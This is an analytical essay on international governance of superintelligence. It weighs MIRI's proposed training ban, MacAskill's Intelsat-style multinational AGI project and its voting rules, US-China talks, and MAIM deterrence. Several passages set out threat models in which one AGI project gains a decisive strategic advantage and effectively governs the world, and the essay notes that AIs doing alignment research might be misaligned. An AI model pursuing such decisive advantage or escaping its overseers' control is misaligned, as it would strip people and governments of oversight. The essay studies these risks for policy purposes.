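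Supporters also argue that having no ban would be worse for freedom. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their plan, but expect that without it a private company would build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company managed to align it, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology. To prevent abuse, they propose multilateral controls, narrow legal powers and transparency. These are sensible, but the draft gives the Council broad powers and provides for no outside court.

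The reply is a good answer to the objection for chips, but a much less convincing one for research, where the authorities would have to watch people. It is also based on comparing a ban with an uncontrolled race, so someone who thought national laws or competition could keep AI developers in check would have less reason to accept the ban's risks.

### How quickly the limits would have to fall

The surveillance needed to enforce a ban would depend heavily on how quickly algorithms became more efficient. Historically, the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the largest group of chips that could safely go unmonitored would shrink at the same rate. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a limit of 16 unmonitored chips falls to 16/*g*ⁿ after *n* years and reaches a single chip when *n* = ln 16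 / ln *g*.

| Yearly improvement (*g*) | Years until the limit falls from 16 chips to one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 1.1 | 29 |

The draft leaves some margin at first, because 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But a ban lasting decades would have to stop almost all progress in algorithms, or inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and think it would be wrong. A single discovery could also sharply reduce the computing needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

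In August 2025, it was not obvious to Scher and colleagues that running existing models, without further training, could contribute much to building superintelligence. But AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a treaty signed today might have to include checks on what people use their models for. These would be more invasive than checks on whether people are training new models.

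People also disagree about whether there is anything to ban. *The misguided panic about superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, calls runaway AI a persistent theme of science fiction, though it supports thoughtful regulation. Scher and colleagues point out that governments have banned a technology early before, with the protocol against blinding laser weapons. A third dispute is whether AI could solve most of the alignment problem itself. If it could, a short pause might be enough, and the permanent machinery of a ban would be hard to justify. Scher and colleagues think relying on this would be an irresponsible gamble, because the AIs doing the work might be misaligned.

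### Support for a ban, and the talks between Washington and Beijing

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Miotti (2026) argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, a former British defence secretary compared the threat to nuclear war and also called for a ban. Governments have been more cautious, and neither Støre and Stubb's call nor Singapore's proposal asks for a ban.

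Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest starting with communication channels between the US and Chinese governments, then adding confidential disclosures about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs, and setting binding limits later.

The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resemble the first of these steps. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year.

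On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

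Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved in the decision (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's account of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI, but it contained no timetable or specific commitments (Daily Sabah, *Trump hails Xi summit as China quietly gains the upper hand*). The next day Trump said the two countries could develop safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", his abbreviation for super intelligence (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

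None of the reported agreements limits training, computing power or research. The dispute over chips could make a later ban harder to verify. Bessent says China is ordering few of the American chips it can still buy because it is trying to build its own chip industry. MIRI's plan depends on a few companies, mostly outside China, making nearly all the best chips. If China succeeded, inspectors would have to monitor a second supply chain, inside one of the two countries able to veto their short-notice inspections.

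## The case for one multinational project to build advanced AI

MIRI's proposed ban might eventually give way to a globally monitored project to develop superintelligence. Others would start with a joint project because they doubt that governments can hold AGI back for long. They want a coalition of countries to build it and keep anyone else from building it first. Members that feared one another would insist on safeguards against any single government taking control. But the coalition would own the technology, which would give it more power than an inspection agency or a standards body. Other countries would be safe only if the coalition's weaker members could restrain the strongest.

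### Earlier plans for joint development

Governments considered joint ownership of a dangerous technology long before AI. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous atomic activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let foreign inspectors into the country and removed its veto over punishments while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that an international monopoly on advanced AI would face some of the same obstacles.

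More recent plans often take CERN, the particle physics laboratory, as their model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so European governments paid for them together, and that the cost of training frontier models is rising in a similar way. But CERN's research has little military value, so even rivals can share it. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese AI project neither feasible nor desirable.

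Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a more ambitious consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and cloud-computing companies would enforce the ban. MIRI's draft treaty used the same ceiling two years later. Any country could join and share in the benefits. The consortium would work in a highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. It would begin with AI for particular scientific problems and move on to general-purpose systems only if it could show that they were safe. Hausenloy and colleagues did not discuss whether governments would accept this plan, and their outline contains no voting rules.

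Belfield's own plan is narrower and more American. The United States, its democratic allies and Western technology companies would form a partnership like the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get access according to what they pay. Belfield ranked this partnership above both a private project and a purely national one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. It ranked second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility.

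The allies would probably have no votes in Belfield's partnership, because the United States would fear gridlock or being outvoted. They could complain, or leave and withdraw their money, chips and engineers. Belfield suggests that they could threaten to build a rival system using Dutch and East Asian chip technology and Canadian or French electricity, but doubts that this threat would be fully credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence against China.

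### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill would give the allies votes. His plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), takes its name and much of its design from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He calls it a work in progress that he does not plan to pursue, and expects many details to be wrong. In footnotes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about the whole idea. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

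The project would have nine founding countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan could join but would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join.

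The founding countries would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. They would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill thinks it would be worth it if the project gets far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments.

Members would stop frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty appended to MacAskill's note is a little less strict. It would let members train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and could verify that the models were not gaining the ability to automate AI research. That threshold is a thousand times MIRI's highest limit.

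Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders to agree.

Countries that stayed out of the project and did not train frontier models would be "in good standing". They would receive some of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. Even countries in good standing would apparently be unable to buy the best chips, because the draft treaty lists access to them as a benefit of membership.

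These arrangements would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies to a single democracy for two reasons. First, each country would fear domination by the others and so demand checks on their power. Second, few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the typical leader in a group of democracies is less likely to want this than a single leader picked at random. He also expects democracies to compromise and reflect on moral questions more than authoritarian governments would. He concedes that a project led by the UN would have more legitimacy, but thinks it would be less feasible, make more concessions to authoritarian countries and risk stalemate in the Security Council.

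### Who could pass or block a decision

Countries would vote in proportion to their ownership shares in the project. The United States would own 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. All countries in good standing would share another 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

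Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. A major decision, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, six would have to agree and any four could block the decision. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would therefore have a joint veto, and the United States and its Five Eyes partners would need at least one other founder to agree.

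The rule on votes gives other countries much less protection. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would have 67 per cent, just over two thirds. All other countries together could have at most 33 per cent, so they could not block a major decision that the founders supported. The shareholders other than the United States would together have only 48 per cent, so the United States could veto any decision.

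The United States' share of the votes could also rise well above 52 per cent, because companies and individuals could buy equity but not vote. If they held *x* per cent of the equity and the project excluded that equity when calculating votes, the American share would be 52/(100 − *x*).

| Equity without votes | American share of votes | Further equity the US would need for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
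| 0% | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| 11.5% | 58.8% | 7.0 points |
| 22% | 66.7% | None |
| 23% | 67.5% | None |

If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting points and could reach two thirds by itself. This may be unlikely, since other countries would have good reason to buy shares. However, the project would sell the shares in stages, and if unsold shares did not count, like those held by companies, the United States would have 67.5 per cent on the first day, before any were sold.

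MacAskill does not say how the project would count these shares, though the treaty could specify this in one sentence. If major decisions required two thirds of all equity, including non-voting equity, the United States would still need 14.7 percentage points from other countries. The other eight founders could then block a decision together even if companies had bought all the equity on sale.

If the United States had two thirds of the votes, the founder count would be the only remaining check on major decisions. The draft treaty leaves it out and requires only two thirds of the votes. Major decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, setting limits on how the AI behaves, judging which countries are in good standing, enforcing the agreement and amending the treaty. With 67.5 per cent of the votes, the United States could make all of these decisions alone.

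The draft treaty also omits the kill switches and the split weights. MacAskill presents it as a fuller version of the same plan, so he may have left these safeguards out without meaning to drop them. But the other founders would depend on these safeguards, and governments would sign only the treaty itself, without the accompanying notes.

### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

MacAskill's main evidence that a dominant country might accept limits is the history of Intelsat, which he and Rose Hadshar describe in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1961 the Soviet Union was winning the space race, but the United States led in communications satellites. President Kennedy decided to build a global network with other countries, partly to win over developing ones. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to carry out the plan.

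The United States then negotiated with a small group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. It kept the talks out of the UN because it expected developing countries to demand one vote each. The interim agreement came into force on 20 August 1964, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

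Members' votes depended on their expected international telephone traffic. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes. Forethought gives the figure as 60.1 per cent, but this does not fit the rest of its account. New members could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, which would have reduced a 60.1 per cent share to 49.9 per cent, below the United States' guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent.

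On 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed support from members with another 12.5 per cent of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, 8.5 per cent was enough if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so with their help the United States could eventually overrule the Europeans. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

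The Europeans accepted these terms because the United States promised to renegotiate them. American negotiators expected to have less influence later, but wanted to control early choices, especially the type of satellite. Intelsat adopted the type they wanted, which stays above one point on the equator. These satellites worked with cheaper ground stations and so suited poorer countries.

New negotiations began in 1969. The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, after two thirds of the interim members had joined, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981). It limited the United States to 40 per cent of the votes, however much the country used the network. It also ended COMSAT's role as manager, after a transition that lasted until 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional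 systems. Competition from these systems and from fibre-optic cables later weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### Where satellites differ from AGI

Intelsat shows that a leading country can accept a smaller role on schedule. But the United States agreed to this when everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. If AI speeds up AI research, the country with the most control over an AGI project during the interim period could instead be much further ahead when negotiations begin. Forethought acknowledges that a country whose dominance was growing might be less willing to trade later influence for early control.

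The draft treaty sets a deadline for permanent arrangements but does not say what happens if members miss it. Founders other than the United States would be safer if the first treaty included a limit on American votes, like Intelsat's 40 per cent, that took effect automatically at a later date. The limit would help only if the United States still had to obey the treaty.

Satellites were also much less dangerous than AGI would be. They had military uses, but armed forces built separate networks for their most sensitive messages. Intelsat could therefore give its members free access to its inventions and technical data. An AGI project would have to keep its most important information, the model weights, from most of its members. A government that quarrelled with the owner of the only AGI might be unable to defend itself, a far more serious risk than losing a telephone service run by Intelsat.

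Private investment also makes agreement harder. A US Senate committee report later said Intelsat was created because individual companies would not take on the risks of a global satellite system. The telephone company AT&T wanted to build a network, but mainly for rich countries, where most of the calls were. AI companies already fund frontier models and serve customers worldwide, so they would lose an existing business if governments took over.

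American dependence on allies strengthens the case for the plan. In the 1960s the United States could build satellites without European technology. It now relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for the best chips, so other countries could withhold technology it needs. MacAskill thinks they could also threaten to supply China, close their markets to American AI or build a competing system, as European countries did in aviation with Airbus. But his plan denies founder status to Taiwan, which has some of the strongest bargaining power.

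In return for sharing some control, the United States would get money, foreign researchers and secure supplies of chips. In 1961 it chose to cooperate under little pressure, because it wanted to impress the rest of the world. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI and says it is already winning. MacAskill expects a deal to become more likely if American leaders come to believe an intelligence explosion is near, although he thinks they probably will not.

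### The exclusion of most of humanity

About 9 per cent of the world's people live in the nine founding countries. MacAskill admits that the arrangement is unjust to the rest. He argues that it may still be the best feasible option, because the United States would not accept less influence, and without a deal other countries might have no say.

The shares reserved for countries in good standing would add little to their influence. Even India, the most populous country, would get only about 1 per cent of the equity this way, and most countries would get less than a tenth of 1 per cent. To sit on the board, a country would need to have contributed more than 1 per cent of the investment. Richer countries could invest enough to qualify, but poorer ones would mostly depend on the project keeping its promises.

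These promises could still be valuable. If AGI came to produce much of the world's income, a small share of the profits might be worth more to a poor country than all the aid it receives. The promise to respect sovereignty would be harder to rely on, because the founders would decide whether a country was in good standing, and a country that lost this status would lose both its access to AI and its protection. An independent court with the power to restore a country's status would make the promise more credible, but the draft treaty does not include one.

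### A monopoly on AGI

MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly, at least briefly, mainly for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which a developer with a bigger lead can take more care without falling behind. A project without serious competitors could pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion, ban particularly dangerous uses of AI and concentrate on protecting its model weights.

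The same monopoly would leave customers without another supplier and the project without outsiders who might find faults in its models. The monopoly would be especially dangerous if the first AGI project became in effect a world government, as some people expect. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States. MacAskill names concentration of power as one of his main hesitations when he compares his plan with well-regulated private development.

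His answer is that the coalition would contain several democracies, each with reasons to resist a dictatorship. This is convincing for decisions that need six founders, but much less so for the others, because the American president's representatives would make those, rather than the typical democratic leader. If deploying a model meant only releasing it to outside users, the United States could decide by simple majority to use AGI inside the project for planning or weapons research. The other founders could prevent this by making internal use a major decision too.

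China might also see the project as a threat. Rendall and colleagues raise this concern about proposals for the United States to win the race and then negotiate from strength, which assume that China would not start a war to prevent it. They do not think China is clearly racing towards superintelligence yet, but it might start racing if it believed that others were. A coalition of American allies that promised to get far ahead could lead China to do so.

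Belfield replies that an American project would be less threatening if it included allies. The United States would find it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret if it had to involve several governments and companies. The project could also show China edited versions of its risk assessments. MacAskill would go further and invite China to join. But China would join too late to have a founder's vote, and it could not block major decisions even with the support of every other non-founder.

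Rendall and colleagues see more promise in joint research on AI safety, which could succeed even if larger plans failed. This research would make the first builder of superintelligence more likely to know how to align it, and no country would have to give up its AI industry. But it would not stop that builder from using an aligned superintelligence against everyone else.

### American seizure of the data centres

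Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, and the companies doing the work would probably be American. The United States might not have to seize these companies openly to control them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how an American government could centralise AGI development. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. The government might use it to take over most of the country's computing power without nationalising any company. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work in practice, particularly without the approval of Congress or the courts.

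The project could not formally punish the United States for doing this, because enforcement is a major decision and the United States would have enough votes, more than a third, to block it. The other founders would have to rely on physical safeguards. MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept kill switches that foreign leaders could use on its territory. He instead suggests that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. That would deter a seizure only if other founders owned many of the chips in the United States. If they could destroy only the chips in their own countries, the United States would be left with the only working half.

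Splitting the weights would protect stored copies. But a model's weights have to be on the chips that run it, so an American data centre might still be able to copy them while the model is running, unless special hardware prevented this.

The allies could also cut off chips and chipmaking equipment. This threat would be strong while the project was growing, but weaker once the United States had enough chips, as Forethought notes. A government that already had AGI might be able to replace its suppliers.

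A defender of the plan can point out that an American project without allies would have none of these safeguards. But a seizure would leave the allies worse off than if they had never joined, because by then they would have paid for the data centres, supplied the chips and stopped their own frontier training. Their governments should therefore compare MacAskill's plan with keeping some AI capacity of their own as well as with a purely American project.

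### Slow decisions and leaks

A committee of governments could take too long to respond to a dangerous model or fall behind a rival. MacAskill worries that bureaucracy and incompetence could even lead to an AI takeover. He proposes giving other countries a say over only a few decisions and letting the United States handle daily business. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this arrangement as the core of the plan. It makes the project faster by giving the United States more power, so addressing the objection that the project would be too slow strengthens the other main objection, that the United States would have too much control.

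The conflict is smaller if the treaty requires agreement for risky steps but lets members stop the project easily. Under MacAskill's rules, four founders could keep a model off the market by refusing to release it. But if the United States wanted to continue a training run and the project's safety policy didn't require a pause, they could stop the run only with the kill switches, which MacAskill intends for cases such as an American takeover of the data centres. The draft treaty requires members to adopt a safety policy by two thirds of the votes. If that policy let any four founders order a short pause, they could respond to a warning within hours without shutting down the data centres, and the United States would still control ordinary work.

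More members would also mean more people who could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, gave the Soviet Union vital information from the American atomic bomb project. Belfield notes that several other spies on that project were American, and that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with its Five Eyes partners. He proposes putting the computing clusters in the United States and letting American agencies run their security. That might keep the weights from China, but it would leave the allies with no physical protection against the United States.

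## Would power be less concentrated without an international body?

Opponents of a powerful international body usually assume that without one, control of AI would stay divided among many countries and companies. If they are right, a joint project like MacAskill's would create an unnecessary monopoly. But if one developer would pull far ahead anyway, the absence of an international body would leave that developer, or its government, unchecked.

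Many experts doubt that power will stay dispersed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. They ranked centralisation of power among the five most severe over the next five years. They gave it a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or a worldwide collapse of democracy, even if practical countermeasures were taken. These results are averages of opinions and do not show how much difference an international body would make.

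### How one project could come to govern the world

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain how a single project could end up in charge. They assume the project can align its AGI, so someone has to choose what the AGI is aligned to. The developers might write its principles into a constitution, but someone would still have to interpret unclear passages and approve changes. By default, the project's governing board would do this, and it would therefore control the AGI and the later systems the project built.

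If the AGI then set off a large enough intelligence explosion, the project would soon have superintelligence. This could give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other actor. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest it might automate almost the whole economy, quickly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Unless others acted quickly, the project would decide what happened to the world. It could give power back, for example by publishing its model weights, but nobody could force it to.

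They present this as a serious possibility that depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how much of it the project can achieve without outside help. If progress soon stalled, or the project still needed Dutch machines to make its chips, other countries would have time to respond.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once AI does much of the research, a century of technological progress might take less than ten years. At the time, the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms were making training three times as efficient each year, and improvements made after training added roughly another factor of three. Together these had the same effect as increasing computing power more than thirtyfold a year, while the world's total research effort grew by less than 5 per cent. At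 ten times the normal speed, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days.

But research that needs slow or expensive experiments would speed up less than mathematics or programming. An army also needs factories and raw materials, so a project could have far better software than its rivals for some time before it could defeat them.

The board's control is uncertain too. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, conspire with it or ignore it.

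### Why a company is less likely to rule than a government

According to MacAskill and Hadshar, a private company is the least likely kind of developer to become a world government, because the government of its home country has far more force. Officials can monitor the company and take it over if it becomes too powerful. The US government's order to Anthropic in June showed how quickly a government can act. But a government also has to know when to act, which is harder while companies largely regulate themselves.

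A government takeover would keep power concentrated in a national project, probably one set up in a hurry and without other countries. No domestic authority would be strong enough to restrain the project, so foreign governments would have to do it. They could threaten to go to war or withhold chipmaking parts unless the leading country gave them the model weights. These threats would be less effective against a group of allies, which would have more military power and might include the whole chip supply chain.

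The members of a joint project would therefore have to restrain one another. As an illustration, MacAskill and Hadshar suppose that each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. The risk would be 20 per cent if one leader could do it alone, but 0.16 per cent (0.2⁴) if four leaders had to conspire.

This calculation assumes that each leader's intentions are independent of the others'. If there were a 5 per cent chance that a war scare would turn all of them towards autocracy at once, adding members could never reduce the risk below 5 per cent. MacAskill's own plan would also let the United States make most decisions alone, and adding members would not reduce the risk from those decisions. He and Hadshar acknowledge that governments can face fewer checks than companies, so a government project might concentrate power more. They argue only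 that the prospect of a world government makes a joint project more attractive than it would otherwise be.

### How large are the leads now?

Today's public models give little sign that any one company is far ahead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests of AI ability. Astra scored 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, closer to the top score than any Google model since February. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Google was two or three months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November, which were again roughly tied.

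The index can miss a lead that a company keeps to itself. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary because they measure different things:

- **User preferences.** On Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 1,503 points to 1,464 in March, as ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* reported. That is a gap of 2.7 per cent, but the percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. A 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model in about 56 per cent of direct comparisons.
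- **Overall performance.** Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the state newspaper was reporting about 3 per cent, in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).
- **Time.** A US government agency tested DeepSeek V4 Pro earlier in 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. The agency thought the gap was growing, but an independent index showed it holding steady, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out.

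These results can all be correct, since people may like a model's answers almost as much as the leading model's even if it is months behind at hacking or abstract reasoning. The lag in months is more useful for judging whether a leader could act before others caught up.

The largest AI supercomputers in the United States have about five times as much computing power as those in China, but several American companies divide that power among them, so no single project controls it all. The US government could change this by pooling the companies' chips.

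American private investment in AI was also 23 times China's in 2025, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion. These figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out Chinese state funds, which invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply, although trade data suggest that smugglers brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

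### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence of faster progress comes from the evaluator METR, which spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

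METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI, though with great uncertainty. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw nothing that would clearly stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this.

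Caution is warranted because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who broadly agreed with METR but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping.

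Some of the earlier acceleration may also have had a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new technique like this may give progress a single large boost, whereas AI that improves AI research could keep accelerating it.

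Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant acceleration of its research process as a whole, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human correction. The company's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). This 30 per cent increase in the monthly rate was not statistically significant.

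The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A 30 per cent increase is at the bottom of METR's range, and a statistically insignificant result does not show that nothing changed. At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the company's faster progress to AI self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*.

Experts also disagree about how AI development will proceed. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes one group that expects automated research to accelerate progress rapidly and another that sees it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. A DeepMind study covered in Exame's *Por que a AGI pode não chegar como ‘momento ChatGPT’* (2026) predicts a series of social changes instead of one sudden jump. It does not rule out further acceleration, but says current methods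 might reach their limits before 2030.

### How a small lead could grow

If AI speeds up research, a short delay can matter much more. Suppose one developer is three months ahead when its research becomes twice as fast. The table shows its lead a year later, measured in months of progress at the old speed.

| When the follower's research also doubles in speed | Lead after one year |
|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader's | 3 months |
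| Three months later, when it reaches the leader's earlier level | 6 months |
| Never | 15 months |

In the middle case, the follower is still three months behind, but each month now brings twice as much progress. If research became ten times faster, the same three-month delay would equal 30 months of progress at the old speed. The delay itself could grow only if something, such as a shortage of chips, stopped the follower from making the same improvements. China is therefore more likely than OpenAI or Google to end up in the last row.

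Anthropic has accelerated, but among its American competitors, OpenAI has so far kept level and Google has narrowed the gap. This counts against the most concentrated version of MacAskill and Hadshar's scenario, though a doubling of speed is small compared with the intelligence explosion they describe.

### Could rivals copy the leader?

Rivals can hire the leader's researchers, train their own models on the answers its models give, or steal those models' weights, so they don't have to make every discovery themselves. The best model with openly available weights performs about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart.

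The atomic bomb is an encouraging but limited precedent. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own, built with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs. The United States did not use its monopoly to take over the world, but it had few bombs at first. An AGI project might gain much more from a four-year monopoly because AGI, unlike a bomb, could help design a better version of itself.

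A leader could also make copying harder by using its best models only for its own research. Competitors could then no longer learn from the models' answers and would have to rely on theft or recruitment. Stolen weights would be less useful to a competitor with fewer chips, because it could run fewer copies of the model.

### Could the threat of sabotage hold a leader back?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that powerful states can already stop one another from dominating through AI. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack one another because both sides would be destroyed.

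If one state tried to gain a decisive advantage, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might begin with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make the steps of escalation clear and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

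If MAIM worked, it could prevent domination without any central authority. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND criticised the idea in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it would have to strike first, based on its guess about a rival's research.

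In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, argued that for the threat to deter anyone, states would have to agree on which activities would provoke an attack and detect them early enough to stop them. Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government that misjudged its rival's progress might attack for no good reason or wait until it was too late. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

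METR's findings make detection look harder. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and still could not say whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A foreign intelligence agency would probably know much less. The speed-up also did not come from faster growth in training compute, which rivals might detect by watching data centre construction.

Sabotage might also only delay a project that had copies of its work elsewhere. Even successful deterrence would mainly protect countries that could carry out such attacks. It could stop the United States and China from overpowering each other, but Kenya or Norway would still depend on American or Chinese technology and have no say in when either country attacked. An international project could face sabotage too. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that countries afraid of a future world government might steal model weights, neglect safety or attack. This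 is one reason the two researchers want the project to share its benefits with countries outside it.

### What fast or slow progress would change

The case for having no central authority is strongest if progress is slow and many developers keep up. Countries could then change suppliers, national laws would have time to adapt, and a tyrannical global authority would be a greater danger than any one developer. If progress were fast and concentrated, neither most countries' sovereignty nor foreign shareholders' votes under Open Global Investment would offer much protection against the leading developer.

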